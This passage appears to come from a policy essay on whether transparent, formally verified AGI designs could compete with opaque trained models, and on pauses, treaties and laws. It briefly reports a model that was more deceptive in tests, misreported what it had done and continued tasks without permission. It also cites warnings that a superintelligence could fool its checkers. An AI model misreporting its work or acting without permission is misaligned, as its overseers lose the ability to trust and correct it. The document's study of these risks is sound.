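With this approach, developers have to interpret the system after training, when the opaque version already exists and its owner most wants to use it. They may also have to repeat this work for every new model, because a feature that researchers have identified in one network can be somewhere else in the next. Better tools reduce the work, but an impatient developer can skip it altogether.

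### Letting AI do the design work

AI systems now write most of the leading laboratories' code and prove hard theorems. If verified systems are expensive because they require expert labour, AI might soon make them affordable.

For a long time, proving that software had the right properties took people a lot of work. Tegmark and Omohundro say it took "gargantuan effort" to write seL4, a small operating-system kernel, and prove its properties. The kernel and other verified components withstood sustained attacks in an American military research programme, including on a helicopter with people aboard. But Ammann notes that the effort needed for a proof has grown steeply with the size of the system. AI agents can now produce more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months, and verification has not kept up.

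The way the effort grows determines how much cheap labour helps. Suppose that the work of proving a system safe is proportional to n^p, where n is its size. If AI makes each unit of that work r times cheaper, the same budget covers a system larger by a factor of

r^(1/p)

Suppose the work needed to verify a system grows with the square of its size (the exponent is invented for illustration). Reducing that work by a factor of 100 would then let developers verify a system only 10 times larger with the same effort. If AI meanwhile helps rivals build systems 100 times larger, verification falls further behind.

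Splitting a proof into parts can greatly reduce the work of finding it. Tegmark and Omohundro illustrate this with a search in which each extra symbol doubles the number of candidate proofs. A 40-symbol proof has about a trillion candidates, while two separate 20-symbol proofs have about two million in total. But a proof splits this neatly only if the system was built in parts, which favours deliberately designed programs over trained networks.

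Developers wouldn't have to trust the AI that found the proofs, because a small program can check every line. In 2021, Yudkowsky warned that a superintelligence could use plausible English arguments to fool the people checking them. A formal proof gives it much less opportunity to do this. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest training the prover only on mathematics and computer science, so that it learns little about the outside world. The specification remains a weak point, because a valid proof of the wrong statement wouldn't make the system safe.

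People would therefore still have to check the specification and the assumptions behind it. If this took a tenth of the total effort and AI couldn't speed it up, the whole project could never go more than ten times faster, however much AI sped up the rest. It is fairly clear what a secure firewall should do, but nobody has written a specification that would make a general intelligence safe, a problem Yudkowsky raised in 2021.

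AI labour would also have to help the transparent project more than its rivals. Suppose that at today's pace an opaque AGI would take T years and a transparent one W years, and that AI speeds up the two projects by factors of s_o and s_t. The transparent AGI comes first only if

s_t / s_o > W / T

If T is four years and W is six, AI has to help the transparent project more than 1.5 times as much. If the transparent design needs an extra 50 years, as in Yudkowsky's reply about doing things the hard way, AI has to help it more than 13 times as much.

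There is some reason to expect a ratio above 1. Formal verification has depended on scarce experts, whereas developers of opaque systems also need enormous training runs, which more programmers can't replace. A proof checker also gives an AI immediate, reliable feedback, but that feedback is just as useful for training opaque models. ARIA is releasing its tools as open source and wants frontier companies to use them to improve their models' formal reasoning. It points out that a model can't easily cheat a checker that demands correctness in every case. The leading companies also own the best AI systems and decide what to use them for.

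Another problem is that AI good enough to design a transparent AGI may appear only shortly before an opaque AGI, or not until afterwards. If it appears shortly before, a company might have only a few months to use it for the design work.

### Who benefits from understanding

Making transparency easier to achieve could also speed up the race, because understanding a system may improve its capabilities before it improves its alignment. Soares made this point in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), and expected AI assistants to help with capabilities long before they could help with alignment, so that alignment would always lag behind.

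Progress on transparency could backfire if it also speeds up opaque AI. Suppose a discovery halves the penalty factor from 100 to 50 but also makes all AI training three times more efficient. If effective computation grows sixfold a year, the transparent project's delay shrinks by about five months, from 2.6 years to 2.2, but opaque AGI arrives about seven months earlier. That leaves everyone less time for other safety work, and the delay is still much longer than any lead the transparent project is likely to have.

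Others welcome the link between understanding and capability, because companies will voluntarily pay for transparency if it makes a system more valuable. In 2021, Omohundro hoped that the inefficiency of neural networks would drive developers towards more precise methods, since the computer processes all the weights even though most are irrelevant to most inputs. Amodei expects interpretability to give Anthropic a commercial advantage where customers need explanations. Mortgage lenders, for instance, may have a legal duty to explain their decisions, which can prevent them from using an opaque model. Ammann expects verified AI to be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year in fields such as balancing the electricity grid and planning clinical trials.

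The two sides agree that understanding is useful but disagree about what developers will do with it. A company that finds a wasteful step inside its network can remove it and profit from a faster model that is as opaque as before, which supports Soares's fear. Some customers do reward transparency. A mortgage lender, for example, needs an explanation with every decision, so its supplier has to keep the system readable enough to provide one. But explaining why a bank refused a loan requires far less than explaining what an AGI is trying to do, and a developer can do the former without understanding most of the system.

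## Paying the cost by agreement or by law

If nobody can nearly eliminate the competitiveness penalty for transparency, developers have to accept it. Paul Christiano argues that one developer can't use an uncompetitive alignment technique alone. A company that accepts a large handicap while its rivals don't will fall behind, and the rivals' systems will then determine what happens. An uncompetitive technique therefore helps only if developers coordinate, either voluntarily or because governments make them. Premise 5 is that no such arrangement could hold other developers back for long enough.

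### How long rivals would have to wait

Rivals have to stop for at least D − L, the delay minus the careful project's lead. With a penalty factor of 100 and effective computation growing sixfold a year, the delay is about 2.6 years. If the careful project has a three-month lead, rivals have to stop for at least about 2.3 years.

This assumes that the rivals stop completely. If they only slow down to a fraction f of their normal speed, the restraint has to last for

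(D − L) / (1 − f)

At half speed, that is about 4.6 years. The rivals would still make 2.3 years of progress in that time, so the slowdown would have to begin while they were at least that far from an opaque AGI. The transparent project would have to continue at full speed.

The lead also depends on who agrees to hold back. If all American companies do, the nearest remaining rival is Chinese. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind, or 13 to 14 months if its companies couldn't follow closely behind American ones. Chinese companies currently train on the outputs of American models, for example, and copy efficiency gains that others have proved. If China holds back too, MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), estimates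 that the next developer might need a couple of years to catch up.

| Who holds back | Lead over the nearest developer outside | Largest penalty factor the lead covers (g = 6) |
|---|---|---|
| One leading company | Up to 3 months | 1.6 |
| All American companies | 6 to 14 months | 2.4 to 8 |
| American and Chinese companies | About 2 years | 36 |

None of these leads is large enough to offset a penalty of 100. But a design with a penalty of 5 might need only an American law, and one with a penalty of 30 might need only a deal between two governments. Reducing the transparency penalty therefore also reduces the number of parties that have to agree.

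### What companies have done on their own

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argued that the industry must slow down enough to develop AI safely. Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. According to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he called the delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

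Anthropic's six-week delay equals half of a three-month lead, but it postpones dangerous AI by much less than six weeks. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled a median postponement of two to three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic delayed one stage of training and continued the rest of its research. Closing a gap of 2.3 years would require a postponement of about 850 days.

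Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Lifland expects that if Anthropic kept this up while AI was taking over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks. Amodei wants a law requiring everyone to wait 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay full automation by about two months, generously assuming that the rule began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model.

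OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* says that the model, due in October 2026, had been more deceptive in tests than its predecessor, sometimes misreporting what it had done, and had continued with tasks without asking the user's permission. But by November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was one of the top two models in the world. Cancelling a release costs a company sales, but it doesn't stop the company from training the next model.

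Companies have sometimes given up more. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, reports that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Amodei later said that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months by doing so. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, calls this "burning a lead" in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. A company can do it without anyone's consent, but it gains only as much time as it is ahead. If it waits longer, it drops out of the race and no longer affects what the leaders build, though it can still publish safety research.

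Amodei's answer is what he calls a race to the top. He asks people who join Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. This may well work for practices that require little of a company. OpenAI, for instance, followed Anthropic in letting outside evaluators work inside the company. It is much less likely to work for a design that needs 100 times as much computation, because a company that copied it would have to give up its place at the frontier.

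Rivals also can't easily check a voluntary delay. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see when training begins. In Fortune (2026), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the companies' slowdowns a good first step but asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". Anthropic had conceded in June that a pause would hold only if all the leading laboratories took part and could credibly show that they had slowed down, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

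### What the law requires

The AI laws passed so far mostly require companies to publish safety information, report incidents and submit to checks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires companies to publish a framework and to report incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028. Under the European Union's AI Act, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must document and evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

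A company can do all of this with a system it doesn't understand. Every leading model on sale in California is still an opaque learned system, more than ten months after SB 53 came into force. An audit might reveal how little a company knows about how its model works, but the company could report this and still sell the model.

Companies may also treat the paperwork as a formality. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 but actually uses another. He doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't game. The penalties are also small. A first violation of the RAISE Act costs at most $1 million, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company the act covers. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) responds to Amodei's comparison of outside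 AI evaluators to bank examiners by arguing that bank regulators have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties.

Amodei's proposed legislation goes further by letting the government block the release of a model, or even its training and use inside the company, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. A regulator with this power could refuse permission to any developer who couldn't explain how a system worked. Transparency would then be a condition of doing business rather than a handicap, at least in one country. But Amodei wants to tie permission to improvements in safety and security generally, and a company could argue that it had achieved these through testing and monitoring.

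Carlsmith is more optimistic about national regulation than about international restraint, though he is still fairly pessimistic overall. He points out that governments already make companies prove that aircraft and nuclear plants are safe. A regulator wouldn't have to build any AI, and the companies could still compete and keep their trade secrets. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also suggests that it may be good to start with domestic rules instead of waiting for an international deal.

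The strongest objection is that other countries would carry on. ChinaTalk disputes the common assumption that China would then take the lead. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have fewer new ideas and models to learn from, and they are also short of chips. On this argument, the United States could accept moderate limits on computation and lose only part of its lead. The argument does not extend to a complete stop of 2.6 years, which would last roughly twice as long as even the 14-month gap.

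### MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI's draft international agreement, published in November 2025, would stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. It is meant to take effect before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research. The United States and China would lead a coalition that would try to bring in every other country and sanction those that refused.

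The treaty's main limit is on training. It would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. The ban would rule out new models on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 whose training took about 4 × 10^24 operations. People could keep using existing models.

To enforce the limit, governments would find the world's AI chips and track new ones from the factory. Anyone who owned more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a facility where inspectors could check their use. Sixteen H100s running at their full theoretical speed would need two years to perform 10^24 operations, so a group with no more than that would find it hard to break the ban quickly.

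The treaty would also restrict research, because better algorithms would otherwise let developers build equally capable systems with less and less computation, making the limit on training less effective. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, which would make it practical to monitor them through interviews, intelligence work and whistleblowers. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

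The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues think a five-year halt might reduce the risk a lot but might not be enough. The conditions for ending the halt could include an alignment field with a record of solving problems over many years, broad agreement that its methods work, and a single AI project under worldwide monitoring.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, by the AI Futures Project, proposes a shorter pause. Semafor's *View* reports that the United States and China would stop frontier research for a couple of years. Progress would then resume slowly, because the plan aims to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The pause would be close to the 2.3 years that a transparent design with a penalty of 100 would need, provided that somebody had already invented it.

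### A halt for everyone

A transparent project would gain little from MIRI's treaty as drafted, because the treaty would stop it too. With OpenAI's 2025 methods, a readable equivalent of GPT-3 would take 30 to 300 times as much computation as the treaty allows. The original GPT-3, which is opaque, stayed below its limit, so a developer could train it again with approval.

This problem arises with any limit that is the same for everyone. Suppose that an opaque AGI takes C operations and a transparent one takes k · C. As algorithms improve, both numbers fall towards the limit, but the opaque AGI always reaches it first. The limit also lengthens the transparent project's delay, because the project can no longer offset part of its penalty by buying more computers. If algorithms improve threefold a year and nobody may use more computation, a penalty of k = 100 means a delay of 4.2 years instead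 of 2.6.

For the transparent AGI to come first, its developers would need permission to use at least k times as much computation as anyone else. If the limit is 10^24 operations and the penalty k is 100, they would need a licence for 10^26. Inspectors would have to make sure nobody used the licence to train an ordinary network, which would be far more capable than anything the treaty allows.

MIRI's draft would also hinder new designs. Inspectors would check that medium-sized training runs use only approved methods, and would treat a novel method as evidence of forbidden research. The restrictions could extend to other approaches to AI that seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. A project like MIRI's own search for a replacement for gradient descent might well be illegal.

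This is consistent with what MIRI's leaders now want. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Soares preferred to "stop entirely" and reach a good future by another route, such as uploading human minds. He suggested turning AI into a science again only as a fallback, and warned that such a science could lead to catastrophe if people used it too early.

Yudkowsky doubted in 2021 that delay would help much if nobody had a technical plan for using the time, but he later called for an indefinite worldwide halt. The two positions are consistent if smarter people are expected to find the plan during the halt. But the doubt still applies to a pause meant to let a transparent AGI catch up. If nobody knows how to design one, a pause of 2.3 years would end with the same opaque systems as before.

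Carlsmith thinks a halt should do more than stop development. He expects that a pause lasting decades would be hard to sustain, since governments change and one might withdraw, so he wants the time spent on alignment research on real AI systems, much of it done by AI. He prefers rules that let developers proceed one step at a time after meeting a safety standard. A transparent project would fit much better into such a system than into MIRI's.

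### Telling a real solution from a false one

Somebody would then have to decide who may proceed, and Soares argued in 2023 that regulators wouldn't be able to. One company would tell them that its tests show the AI can't yet deceive people, another that its AI behaves submissively, and a third that its AI systems will report one another. Perhaps nobody understands these systems well enough to proceed, but no applicant has a reason to say so. The applicants also have money and status, and an official who can't say exactly what knowledge is missing will find it hard to keep refusing them.

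Soares described conditions under which licensing might work. Several teams would first have to show that they understood existing AI systems in detail. They could write small programs by hand that do things only trained networks could do before, or predict strange failures before anybody had observed them. Regulators could then follow the scientists' consensus about which theories deserved a larger test. Soares wasn't thrilled with the idea but thought a civilisation might survive it.

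Transparent designs are well suited to such tests. When OpenAI's researchers studied how their sparse model closes brackets, they predicted that it would fail on very long lists, and it did. A regulator could check that prediction without understanding the circuit. Licences could depend on a record of correct predictions about increasingly important behaviour, which would reward developers for understanding their systems. Soares's objection is therefore weaker against a transparent AGI than against an opaque one that has only passed its tests.

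It doesn't disappear, because a system can look transparent without being so. A company could present a high score on a measure like Guide Labs' as proof that it understands its model, even if the score came mostly from concepts nobody has named. Even a correct theory might fail when it matters most. Soares gives the example of Newton's mechanics, which made excellent predictions for centuries but would misdirect a spacecraft travelling close to the speed of light. Similarly, an AGI that could take power would be in a situation its developers could not have tested.

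Licensing is harder still between rival countries. An American company could show its plans to an American regulator, but an international body would include Chinese staff, or people secretly working for China. Carlsmith thinks the United States would assume that its secrets would leak immediately, possibly to a hidden Chinese project. A transparent design could make this worse, because the case for its safety explains what every part does and why, which is nearly a blueprint. Disclosure might be acceptable to developers who wanted others to adopt the design, as MIRI did when it hoped to pass its findings on. A government that saw AGI as its most important military asset would be unlikely to accept it.

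### Secret projects

A pause also gives an advantage to anyone who secretly ignores it. Suppose that a hidden project has a fraction q of the computation that the leaders had when they stopped, and that it improves its algorithms by a factor of a each year. It reaches the leaders' old level after

t = ln(1/q) / ln a

Carlsmith uses an older estimate that the computation needed for a given ability halves every eight months. At that rate, a project with a tenth of the leaders' computation would reach their current ability in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would take about four and a half.

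A pause of 2.3 years holds only if q, the hidden project's computation as a fraction of the leaders', is smaller than a^(−2.3), where a is the factor by which algorithms improve each year. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the rate that Scher and colleagues use, the hidden project must have less than about 8% of the leaders' computation. If they improve sixfold, it must have less than about 1.6%. These limits apply if the leaders stopped just short of AGI. If they stopped earlier, the hidden project would have further to go, which is a good reason to pause early. Scher and colleagues add that nobody can reliably predict when an AI will become dangerous.

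A country would have trouble hiding several percent of the world's AI chips, because they come from a few factories and need a lot of electricity. Research on algorithms is much easier to hide, because a small team doesn't need a large building, though it does need some computation for experiments. Progress would probably slow during a pause because fewer people would be working on it, but AI systems that do research could speed it up. Scher and colleagues also worry about sudden jumps, citing an estimate that the transformer alone was worth about two years of ordinary progress.

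Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing world-ending AI for at least a few years, but that hidden research might make a pause of several decades impossible. If he is right, MIRI's preferred halt would be the hardest to maintain, and premise 5 is much more doubtful for a transparent design that is two or three years behind than for one that nobody has invented.

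The checks needed to rule out secret research could themselves be dangerous. Scher and colleagues concede that better algorithms would eventually make home computers powerful enough to matter, and they don't think governments should monitor people's home computers. This is one of their reasons for restricting research from the start.

### What waiting would cost

Waiting delays whatever good a safe AGI could do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

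Carlsmith discusses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's attempt to measure how much a delay would harm people alive today. About 60 million people, or 0.75% of the world's 8 billion, die each year. If a safe superintelligence would end all these deaths, a year's delay benefits people now alive only if it lowers the risk that AI kills everyone by at least roughly 0.75 percentage points. A pause of 2.3 years would have to lower it by about 1.7 points, and a halt of 30 years by about 20. Bostrom concludes that a pause of a few years can be justified but one of a decade or more generally can't, even if the initial risk is very high.

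The figure for a short pause is low if the danger is close to as great as MIRI believes. A transparent AGI that reduced the risk of extinction from 10% to 5% would provide nearly three times the benefit needed to justify waiting 2.3 years. Carlsmith also objects that the calculation leaves out future generations, whose interests favour a longer wait. But he accepts that the rate of progress matters. If people stopped learning how to make AI safer, each additional year of waiting would lead to more deaths without reducing the risk.

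People would also lose less than if they had no AI at all, because both MIRI's treaty and Plan A would let them keep using existing systems. A Semafor writer thinks current AI could drive years of innovation and growth even if frontier development stopped immediately.

The concentration of power is a harder problem. MIRI's draft would put the United States and China in charge of the world's AI chips and give governments new reasons to watch researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, since an aligned superintelligence built by a private company might leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology. Carlsmith takes both dangers seriously. National regulators can stay separate from the companies they regulate, but he sees no neutral party that could regulate countries. A treaty might therefore push towards a single world project, or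 towards one country enforcing the rules on all the others by military force. He also warns that a pause could let authoritarian countries catch up with democratic ones.

The danger with a transparent AGI is greatest at the end of the pause. The exemption that lets one project use far more computation than anyone else also gives its owners the only AGI. Transparency would help them control it, but might do nothing to protect everyone else from them.

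### Whether governments would agree

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' situation to a game in which each player does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Carlsmith thinks the game between countries may be easier. In his example, a country faces a 50% chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if it lets its rival build it first, and 10% if neither rushes.

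Suppose a world led by your own country is worth 1, a world led by the rival is worth v, and extinction is worth 0. A shared world is worth (1 + v)/2, halfway between the first two. If the rival is racing, you get 0.5 by racing and at most 0.4 by holding back, so you race. If the rival is holding back, you still get 0.5 by racing, but you get 0.9 · (1 + v)/2 by holding back, which is more than 0.5 whenever v is greater than about 0.11. A country would therefore keep to a pause that its rival was keeping, unless it thought a world led by that rival was almost as bad as extinction.

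So both racing and waiting can be stable, and each side's choice depends heavily on what it expects the other to do. But the example depends on both governments believing the danger is real. A government that puts the risk of extinction at 1% has little reason to wait and may not want an agreement.

The American government has shown little sign of wanting such an agreement. In September 2026, President Trump called the push for a slowdown a conspiracy, according to ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*. In November, he told foreign leaders that the United States opposes "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in 2025 to accept a halt. They propose starting with smaller steps that build trust and adding the strict limits later. The two governments have taken one such step, a hotline for reporting AI incidents,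 but this falls far short of inspecting each other's data centres.

Opinion elsewhere has moved quickly. In July 2026, employees of the leading companies published a letter asking governments to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. The ban would also apply to a transparent superintelligence. Christiano, who had spent years trying to reduce the alignment tax, said in November that AI might take over within 6 to 12 months. According to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There’s No Time*, he called for a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state.

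Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. Lifland replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, much longer than the American lead over China, so the two countries need an agreement. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate. If China insisted on racing anyway, he would have American developers resume as slowly as they could without losing. The time available to build a transparent AGI would then again be limited to the American lead, plus whatever time the United States could gain by slowing China down.
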